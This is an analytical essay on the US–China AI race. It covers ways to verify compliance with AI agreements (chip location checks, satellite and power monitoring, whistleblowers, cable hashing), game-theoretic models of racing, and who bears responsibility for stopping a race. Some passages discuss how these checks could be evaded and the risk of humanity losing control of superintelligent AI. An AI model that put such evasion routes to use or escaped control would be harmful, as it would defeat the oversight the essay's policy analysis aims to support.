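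A later version could do without many of the visits. Trusted servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another device. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this kind of check as new but not invasive, and treats export controls as a chance to test it before an AI treaty depends on it. American rules on where Chinese companies may keep their H200s could provide such a test.

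New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the packaging step for the best AI chips, three firms make the necessary memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these factories could follow each new chip to its destination. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, or the count would leave out the chips that Beijing wants its companies to prefer.

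Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could account for all but roughly a million. If those matched the chips in the earlier example, they would be enough for more than 30 such training runs at once. They are probably scattered among many owners, but counting chips alone cannot rule out a large hidden cluster.

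### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can photograph a state's large data centres without its permission, and the buildings are recognisable from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the signs: wide halls with flat, pale roofs, rows of backup generators, electrical substations and clusters of big cooling fans. At sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, the images did not always match what the companies had announced. Images can't show how many chips a building holds, what type they are or what they are computing. The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, which are larger than the 40 MW example.

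Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site a tenth that size can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure rests on one open-source study, whose software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

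Infrared images show heat, which every data centre has to release. Baker and colleagues treat them, like ordinary satellite images, as a supplement to the six layers, useful mainly for choosing which sites to inspect. Heat shows that a building uses a lot of power, but the building could be a factory rather than a data centre.

Electricity records have the same weakness. AI chips in training tend to draw power steadily, and a utility can easily see a constant load of 10 MW. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 large crypto-mining sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty that Scher helped to write, notes that satellites can see the power lines leading to such places. It considers sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter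 to make sure none has become a data centre. To find a 0.4 MW experiment this way, inspectors would have to visit a vast number of ordinary businesses.

Deliberate concealment makes all this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. The illustrative training run of 10^26 FLOP would need a site in that range. Satellites would therefore probably find the site if its owners were careless, but might miss it if a government had planned for years to hide it.

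An agreement could give inspectors the right to visit any suspicious building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has such a rule, with no right of refusal, but no country has ever used it, according to Scher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey, finds useful precedents in that treaty and in the way governments use banks to monitor money. Companies that rent out chips can report suspicious customers as banks do, but there is no such intermediary when a state or company keeps its own chips in its own building.

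### What people could reveal

Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal them. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on leading models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

If each of 287 people independently had, say, a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. The real chances would not be independent, since a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Even so, the calculation shows why whistleblowers, like satellites, are less likely to expose a small research team than a big training project.

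Scher suggests that governments encourage whistleblowers with secure reporting channels, asylum for them and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding covert projects. The case of Biopreparat supports his view, because a defector revealed its true size, although only after 17 years.

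Interviews might catch people who would never volunteer information. Scher would fund research into better lie detection, although he accepts that scientists have not found polygraphs reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the results. Their caution seems right, since every security service involved would end up with the tool.

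Automation threatens this approach. If AI does most of the research, a secret project will need fewer engineers, and perhaps only a few managers and maintenance workers will know what it is for. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Once these systems are good enough at research, a government would need only chips to continue in secret. However, inspectors could monitor AI systems doing research at declared sites far more closely than they could decently monitor people.

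### Monitoring and secrets

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep inspectors out. The numbers that make up a trained model can be worth billions of dollars and would fit on a few storage drives. An inspector who could read a company's code might steal its best ideas, and a rival military could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

Baker and colleagues think a list of sites is easier to share than models and code. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the same risk. For models and code, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could agree on a test in advance and run it inside hardware that neither could read. The inspector would learn only whether the model had passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, but the pilot didn't involve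 a hostile state trying to cheat.

Another method would leave the data with its owner until an inspector had a reason to ask for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world that would calculate a short code, called a hash, from all the data passing through. If anyone later changed the data, the hash would no longer match. An inspector could choose some of the hashes and require the owner to send the matching data to a closed facility, which would test it for violations without showing it to anyone. This would make it much harder to send the results of secret work out through the monitored cables. It would not cover a building that inspectors didn't know existed, and the later conference version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), excludes undeclared compute from its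 scope.

Random checks could keep costs and intrusion down, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid being caught every time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online proposal that relies on this principle, notes that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. If a cheat can always blame a malfunction, the checks lose much of their deterrent effect, but if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, they will accuse honest states.

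These replies only partly answer the objection about secrets, because most of the technology that would protect them is still experimental. Counting chips and using cameras would expose relatively little and could begin soon. Checking what the chips did would require either deep access to a company's work or tools that rival states have no reason to trust yet. Scher also warns that a government could use the same monitoring to suppress researchers' legitimate work or persecute its opponents.

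### How much confidence, and how soon

Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that inspectors with continuous access, cameras and sensors could prevent violations involving chips already under control, because they could shut the site down as a last resort. They are much less confident about finding hidden chips. They don't discuss how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement or what either would do after catching the other in a violation.

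None of this work measures the probability of catching a cheat. Baker and colleagues say that states "could eventually verify compliance" with rules on large-scale AI if researchers first solve a long list of problems. They mention 90% confidence only as an example of what an inspecting party might accept. Scher, who helped draft a treaty that would require a ban on research, remains uncertain how easy it would be to check such a ban.

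Strong checks at declared sites can't make up for weak ones elsewhere, because a cheating state will choose whichever route is less likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors would catch secret work at a declared site 95% of the time but find a hidden site only 30% of the time. A cheating state would use the hidden site, so inspectors would have only a 30% chance of catching it. If the estimated chance of cheating was 30% before the inspection, finding nothing would lower it only to about 23% by Bayes' rule.

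Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the great majority of their methods needed years of research, though they thought inspections could often replace missing technology if governments were willing. Progress in the two years since has mainly been in proposals rather than working technology. Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and signed statements by employees would be easy to introduce, but methods for checking how chips are used still need substantial development. Cankaya, in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres, but presents it as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes.

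Delay makes inspection and monitoring harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development and finds that, as computing power grows, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving other countries less time to respond. Better methods have a similar effect. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the training run that first needed 29,000 chips would need about 3,200 after two years. Its power use would fall from 40 MW to 4.5 MW, below what satellites can reliably find. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that inspection could hold back any particular capability for ever, but they think it could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others acquire those systems.

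## When doubt about a rival justifies racing

Even good inspections would leave a government with some doubt about its rival, and it would still have to decide whether to race. How much doubt it can accept depends on what it stands to gain or lose by racing or by holding back. Most people who argue about this have one of two simple games in mind.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and wants to race only if the other races. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag goes hungry if his partner runs after a hare.

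In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but that the real situation is closer to a stag hunt. The table shows the payoffs they assign to one side in each game, where higher numbers are better.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | Prisoner's dilemma: race | Stag hunt: hold back | Stag hunt: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
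| Rival races | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A government in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't need to know its rival's intentions to decide whether to race, because it would race whether or not its rival did. It might still want the information to police an agreement. In a stag hunt, the rival's intentions can determine whether the government races. American officials who say that their country must race because China is racing are therefore reasoning as if they were in a stag hunt.

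Both games treat the rival's choice as fixed, but in a security dilemma one side's precautions change what the other side wants to do. What a government knows about its rival's intentions then goes out of date as soon as the government acts on it. The government also needs to know how the rival would respond, which the rival itself may not know yet.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race that has already begun. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

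A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering s adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the winner's AI would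 cause a disaster half the time.

If every team knows every capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, again capped at 1. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival, with an enmity of 1, would run a 90% risk of disaster. This closely resembles Amodei's claim that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

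The formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The danger is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rival's. It is usually highest when they know both, because a team that can see a close rival knows that a small cut in safety might decide the race. The last row is an exception because a weak team that knows only its own capabilities takes risks even if it is comfortably ahead, and at low enmity this can do more harm than full knowledge. More competitors also increase the danger in most settings. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the first row becomes 60% and the 42% becomes 67%.

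The information in this model is about capability. Every team is racing and none can drop out, so the result doesn't show that a government is better off not knowing its rival's intentions. But it does matter for how inspectors check those intentions. A rival would learn from a count of chips both whether there is a race and how close it is, while a sealed test that reports only pass or fail would reveal less. The United States and China already know roughly how their published AI models compare. If the gap is only a few months, that may be the kind of narrow lead at which the leader in the race model takes the greatest risks.

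In two newer models, firms can decide how far to go. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms whose risk of disaster is high relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, as in a stag hunt. When they can't monitor one another properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the others will give up first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before outsiders can observe the capabilities a firm has developed internally. A government that waited to see its rival stop would also be relying on old information.

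### How likely must the rival be to race?

An example with invented numbers can show how much doubt would justify racing. In it, the United States values an AI catastrophe at 0, dominance by the rival at 0.3, restraint on both sides at 0.9 and American dominance at 1. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if only one side races and 40% if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, the United States wins 70% of the time.

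The four possible combinations have these expected values for the United States:

- Both hold back: 0.9
- Only the United States races: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Only the rival races: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Both race: 0.6 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.474

If the rival holds back, the United States loses 0.1 by racing (0.9 − 0.8). If the rival races, the United States gains 0.234 by racing too (0.474 − 0.24). This makes it a stag hunt. Let p be the probability that the rival will race whatever the United States does. Racing pays if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

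0.234p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

0.334p > 0.1

p > 0.299

The United States should therefore race only if it thinks its rival is more than about 30% likely to race anyway. The threshold is always the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so readers who disagree with these payoffs can substitute their own.

In the example, the United States would also gain from knowing the rival's intentions. At a probability of 30%, it can expect about 0.70 whether it races or not. If it knew the rival's choice and could match it, it could expect 0.77 (0.3 × 0.474 + 0.7 × 0.9).

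Now suppose that American racing has an even chance of drawing in a rival that would otherwise have held back. Racing against such a rival is no longer worth 0.8, because half the time it leads to a two-sided race:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.474 = 0.637

The loss from racing rises to 0.263 (0.9 − 0.637), while the gain against a rival that would have raced anyway is still 0.234. The threshold becomes 0.263 / (0.263 + 0.234), or about 53%.

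Finally, if the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race is 70% instead of 40%, such a race is worth 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.237 to the United States, slightly less than the 0.24 it would get by letting the rival race alone. Racing is therefore never the better choice, even against a rival that is certain to race.

Both observers from the earlier example of denials and inspections would find racing justified at a threshold of 30% but not at 53%. The one who starts at 30% would be at 42% after the rival refused to open its sites, and the one who starts at 70% would be at 31% even after the rival had opened them. For both, the decision depends on whether American racing would provoke the rival, which inspectors can't tell them.

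### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that countries that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, coming second could mean permanent rule by an authoritarian state. A democracy might reasonably accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to avoid that. The paper also quotes Amodei, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He has since asked American companies to slow down.

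Aschenbrenner also expected a lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of the lead and spend the time on safety during an intelligence explosion. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country level with its rival could do neither. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report a related argument that safety researchers need the most advanced systems, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI would also slow safety research.

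Restraint may also reward a deceptive rival. A rival that intended to race would gain most by persuading the United States to stop first, so it might sign an agreement and break it, as the Soviet Union did with the treaty banning biological weapons. In the worked example, the United States would get 0.24 if it trusted a deceptive rival, about half of what it could expect from an open race.

A country that lost the race might also get no second chance. An online post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing, who says that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction. The loser couldn't suddenly build its own AI in retaliation, and Ash thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports a similar warning from Vice President JD Vance, that pausing for safety could leave Americans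 "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The argument about deceivers depends on what the rival wants. A rival gains by cheating only if it prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it would cheat only if it expected the United States to cheat. But if Beijing thought there was almost no risk of losing control of AI, it could be in a prisoner's dilemma while Washington was in a stag hunt, and it would have good reason to lie. Its public warnings about losing control are slight evidence that it takes the risk seriously, but a deceiver would issue them too.

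Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on the leader using its lead as he describes. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the intended goals. They also doubt that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, or could then impose its safety rules on Beijing without unacceptable consequences.

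### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept two of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They conclude that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. It might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no race to win. It might also hold back if it didn't know how far the project had got, though Katzke and Futerman think a project this large would be very hard to hide. Or it might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.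 Espionage makes the problem worse, because if spies can steal the results, the leader gains no lasting advantage, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

Seeking a decisive advantage also makes losing control of AI more likely. Rivals could copy gradual improvements, or intervene before these added up to much, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. Developers would then have little time to learn how to control the new system, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be especially dangerous. Even if they kept control of it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own democracy.

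Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that racing can still be rational. Suppose the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence and accept the 10% risk. But if an agreement could lower the chance of China building it to below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back.

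Katzke and Futerman use a stag hunt to show why an agreement to hold back could work. Each side gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. Racing therefore leaves a side 8 points worse off against a restrained rival and 1 point better off against a racing one, so it is the better choice only if the rival is more than 8/9 (about 89%) likely to race. They therefore think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs only to illustrate the game, so the 89% has no better basis than the 30% in the worked example.

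Their criticism applies to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expected a smaller advantage could avoid this criticism, but would have less reason to race. Arbel and Tokson, who consider that case, argue that an American lead in AI would be worth having, like a lead in any other industry, but wouldn't justify giving up the usual weighing of costs and benefits. The racers' best reply is probably that an intermediate advantage is possible, large enough to coerce a rival but gradual enough to control. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely because rivals would anticipate it.

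Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the stag hunt in three steps. They start with the prisoner's dilemma in the table above and lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1. One reason is that racing adds to several separate risks that better technical control over AI wouldn't remove, such as nuclear war and the misuse of AI by whoever controls it. Another is that researchers would have less time to study each generation of AI. If a race doubles the speed of development, they will have half as long before stronger systems replace it.

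They next lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader might not be able to dominate anyone. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and could catch up by stealing the leader's models. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

Only after the last step can a state have some doubt about its rival and still do better by holding back. Before that step, a state gets 3 against a restrained rival whether or not it races, and gains 1 by racing against a racing rival, so even a tiny chance that the rival will race would justify racing. After it, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much cooperation would achieve. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but the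 order is only enough to identify which game the two sides are playing, and a government would need the sizes of the payoffs to work out how much doubt justifies racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a state should race against a rival that was certain to race no matter what. They think no such rival exists, and that holding back makes a state's rivals less likely to race.

### A race that talk of a race could start

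Rendall and colleagues see a "triple risk" in an American race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They fear that the American story of a race could draw China into racing, and they agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh that people and organisations linked to the United States have constructed almost all of that story. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and Rendall and colleagues compare them with earlier groups that had inside knowledge of a foreign threat and something to gain by exaggerating it.

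Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Each round of investment gives both countries more evidence that the race is real. A leader's success also shows its rivals what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, but did not explain its methods. DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last, such as the lead in building machines that make advanced chips, but they argue that AI methods spread much more easily.

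Nobody has measured how much American racing leads China to race, and the even chance in the worked example is only a guess. Beijing's reluctance to import H200 chips suggests that the effect on the Chinese government has been fairly weak so far. Chinese companies have moved further towards self-improving AI, but competition for customers might have caused that even without any talk of a race.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share its research on keeping AI under control, even if China offers nothing in return. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think research on controlling AI could succeed where limits on AI fail, because better algorithms are likely to eventually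 make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

They also think that sharing would signal a wish to avoid a race. The signal is probably weak, because by their own argument a racing country would also benefit if its rival's AI were safer, so it might share the same research. Sharing would be better evidence of restraint if the research also helped the rival build more capable systems, since a racing country would have more to lose by sharing it. Safety research could still prevent a disaster, even if it gave Beijing no evidence of American intentions.

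### The assumptions that decide the answer

Each row of the next table changes one or two assumptions in the worked example and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | Racing pays if the rival's chance of racing anyway is above |
|---|---|
| A one-sided race carries a 5% risk of catastrophe | Any level |
| Dominance by the rival is as bad as catastrophe (0) | 19% |
| No change | 30% |
| A restrained United States has an even chance of catching a secret race in time to join it, and then wins half the time | 39% |
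| A one-sided race carries a 5% risk, and American racing has an even chance of drawing in the rival | 50% |
| American racing has an even chance of drawing in the rival | 53% |
| Dominance by the rival is bad but bearable (0.6) | 68% |
| A two-sided race carries a 70% risk of catastrophe | Never |

The case for racing is strongest if the United States can race alone fairly safely. If the risk of a one-sided race is below 10%, racing alone is worth more than the 0.9 from mutual restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, seems to take a similar view of military AI. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent domination also lowers the amount of doubt needed to justify racing, but a government could still accept a small amount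 of doubt without racing.

The case against racing requires either a serious risk of catastrophe or a rival whose behaviour depends on what the United States does. On the first condition, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that risks which accumulate during a race could make cooperation possible. The rival's response can matter even when the risk is low. If a one-sided race carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the United States would race against any rival whose choice was fixed. But if its own racing might provoke the rival, it should hold back unless the rival is at least 50% likely to race anyway.

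A government could also make itself less vulnerable to losing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States strengthen its AI industry against shocks and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. If such preparations raised the value of living with a dominant rival from 0.3 to 0.6, the United States could hold back until it thought China 68% likely to race, even if it had learned nothing new about China.

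## Who ought to stop a one-sided race

A government can use payoffs to judge whether racing is in its own interest, but an AI system that escaped human control would endanger people in Kenya and Brazil as much as those in the country that built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the danger to people in other countries aside in *Against racing to AGI* because they want to show that racing is a mistake even for a selfish state. Anyone who cares about those people also has to ask who should stop a state that races alone. In what follows, the United States is the racing state and China the rival, although American companies behave more like racers than their government does.

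### Four grounds and five candidates

There are four usual grounds for making someone responsible for stopping a danger: they caused it, they can stop it, they know about it, or it is their job. Suppose a camper leaves a fire burning in a dry forest. The camper caused the danger, a passer-by with a bucket of water could end it, a walker on a distant hill has seen the smoke, and the forest service has the job of putting out fires.

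The grounds often apply to different people. The camper may have gone home, and the walker may have no water. The political philosopher David Miller argued in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) that no single principle gives the right answer in every case. Knowledge usually creates a smaller duty than the other grounds, since the walker only has to tell someone who can help. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for anyone whose job is to look, such as a forest service that missed the smoke because it left its watchtower empty.

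The table applies the four grounds to a one-sided American race.

| Candidate | Causing the danger | Being able to stop it | Knowing of it | Holding the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Encourages the companies and buys from them | Could stop all of them with one law | Relies heavily on what companies report | Must protect its own people |
| US companies and their staff | Build the systems | Can stop only their own work | Know most | Directors answer to owners; some staff have safety jobs |
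| Chinese government | Does little, if it is not racing | Could negotiate or attack | Sees the work from outside | Must protect its own people |
| Other states and international bodies | Some supply chips and machines | Suppliers could slow the work | Mostly know what is public | The UN Security Council is responsible for peace |
| All of them jointly | Cause all of it | Could set a lasting limit | Could pool what they know | No such office exists |

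The US government has the strongest responsibility to stop a one-sided race, mainly because it has the most power to do so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which studies how the United States could show rivals that it is holding back, considers the objection that companies have more motive and ability to build powerful AI than the government does. It notes that the government has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military awards with a ceiling of $200 million, and might work more closely with such companies later. These awards are small compared with the companies' own spending, so they make the government only a minor cause of the race. But Congress could stop every American developer at once, which no company could do, and an agreement among the companies to hold back might break antitrust law.

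The companies are the main cause of the danger and know the most about it. Each can stop its own work and tell the government what it has found. Officials can't act on internal test results they have never seen, so a company that hides a dangerous result is partly responsible if the government fails to act.

If China isn't racing, it has caused little of the danger, but it could still help by making its restraint easier to check. That would deprive American racers of their usual justification. Other countries have more influence than their own AI work suggests, because the Dutch government could stop ASML from exporting its chipmaking machines and Taiwan could restrict chip packaging. Either would suffer serious consequences for defying Washington. The Security Council has the most relevant mandate, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

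Only joint action could limit the technology for long. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and a ban in one country would then achieve little. But humanity as a whole can't limit the technology without some way of deciding who does what. Until governments create one, assigning the task to humanity makes nobody in particular responsible for it.

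### Many hands

It is similarly hard to hold any one person responsible for what a large organisation does, because so many people contribute to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. An engineer among the 287 contributors to GPT-4 could say that the model would have been built without her, and a manager could say that he was carrying out the company's plan. The chief executive could say that investors would have replaced him if he had refused. If we accept all these excuses, nobody is responsible for the model.

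The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that avoids this result. They count how many other people would have to choose differently before one person's choice decided the outcome. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When a motion passes by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, since any of them could have defeated it. When it passes by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

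Suppose four American companies race, nobody else does, and the danger lasts until all four stop. One company's choice to stop would end the danger only if the other three had already stopped, so each company has a responsibility of 1/4. The government could stop all four with one law, so it has a responsibility of 1.

Oddly, a company could lower its score on this measure by persuading others to join the race. The measure also doesn't account for a person's role, so a safety manager and a cleaner would get the same score if the project could do equally well without either. Thompson preferred to judge officials personally, by what they did and what they could reasonably have known. Under his approach, a safety manager who approves a dangerous training run is responsible for approving it, even if a colleague would have done the same.

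Conscientious staff can't solve the whole problem from inside their own companies. Rendall and colleagues cite the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome. If five companies independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A government can reduce this risk by requiring every company to pass the same independent check.

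### "If we stop, they will do it"

Racers often reply that stopping would be pointless because China would build the same systems. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams considered a similar excuse. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only results matter, George should accept and work with less zeal than the other chemist would. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked something important, that George himself would be making the weapons.

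Even judged by results, the excuse holds only if four things are true. The rival must be racing or about to start. It must be able to reach dangerous AI about as soon without an American race, and its AI must be at least as dangerous as America's. There must be no better protection than racing. The condition about timing is doubtful for China, because its laboratories learn from American models and would probably progress more slowly if American companies stopped.

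The excuse also confuses who races with how dangerous the race is. The last section's invented example put the risk of catastrophe at 20% with one racer and 40% with two. On those figures, American racing adds 20 percentage points whether or not China races. It gives the United States some protection against Chinese domination if China is racing, but if China is holding back, Americans impose the same extra risk on everyone else without needing that protection. They might still gain wealth and power, but those are much weaker reasons for endangering people who have no say.

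Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a similar result. If both countries race, China would have to stop before the American choice decided whether the danger continued, so the United States has a responsibility of 1/2. If the United States races alone, its responsibility is 1. For an actor unsure of the facts, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average of the possible responsibility scores, weighted by their probabilities. An American government that thinks China 30% likely to be racing has a degree of blame of 0.85 (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1). At 70% it is 0.65, and at 100% it is 0.5, so stronger evidence that China is racing reduces the blame but never removes it.

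American companies are also racing one another, and each can use the same excuse about its competitors. The excuse may be reasonable for a company facing a reckless competitor, but it is also a reason to ask the government for a law restraining them all. A company that uses the excuse while lobbying against such a law is helping to keep its competitors unrestrained. The government can't use this excuse about American companies, because it could stop all of them.

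The best reply is that China might start racing later. *Against racing to AGI* describes the case for racing as requiring only that another country is racing or is likely to start. The physicist Steve Hsu's contacts in China expected to copy an American breakthrough within a few years, so a country that isn't racing today could still become a dangerous rival.

The United States could safely wait only if it could notice a rival's serious effort to build dangerous AI, and its companies could restart and catch up, before the rival finished. If the rival needed 24 months from the start of that effort, and the United States took nine months to notice and six more to catch up, it would have nine months to spare. If the United States took four years to notice, as it did to disprove the missile gap, the rival would finish first. China may also need much less than 24 months, since its companies already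 trail American ones by only months.

The possibility that China will start racing later is therefore a good reason for the United States to watch closely and stay ready to resume racing. It is a weaker reason to race now, especially if American success would persuade China to begin. It is also a reason to seek an agreement while China is still holding back, since a country that has invested heavily in a race will probably be harder to persuade.

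### Who spread the story of the race

The companies may also be partly responsible for the belief that China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues make this accusation in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper on the technology industry's influence over American policy towards China. One of them presents much of the evidence in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

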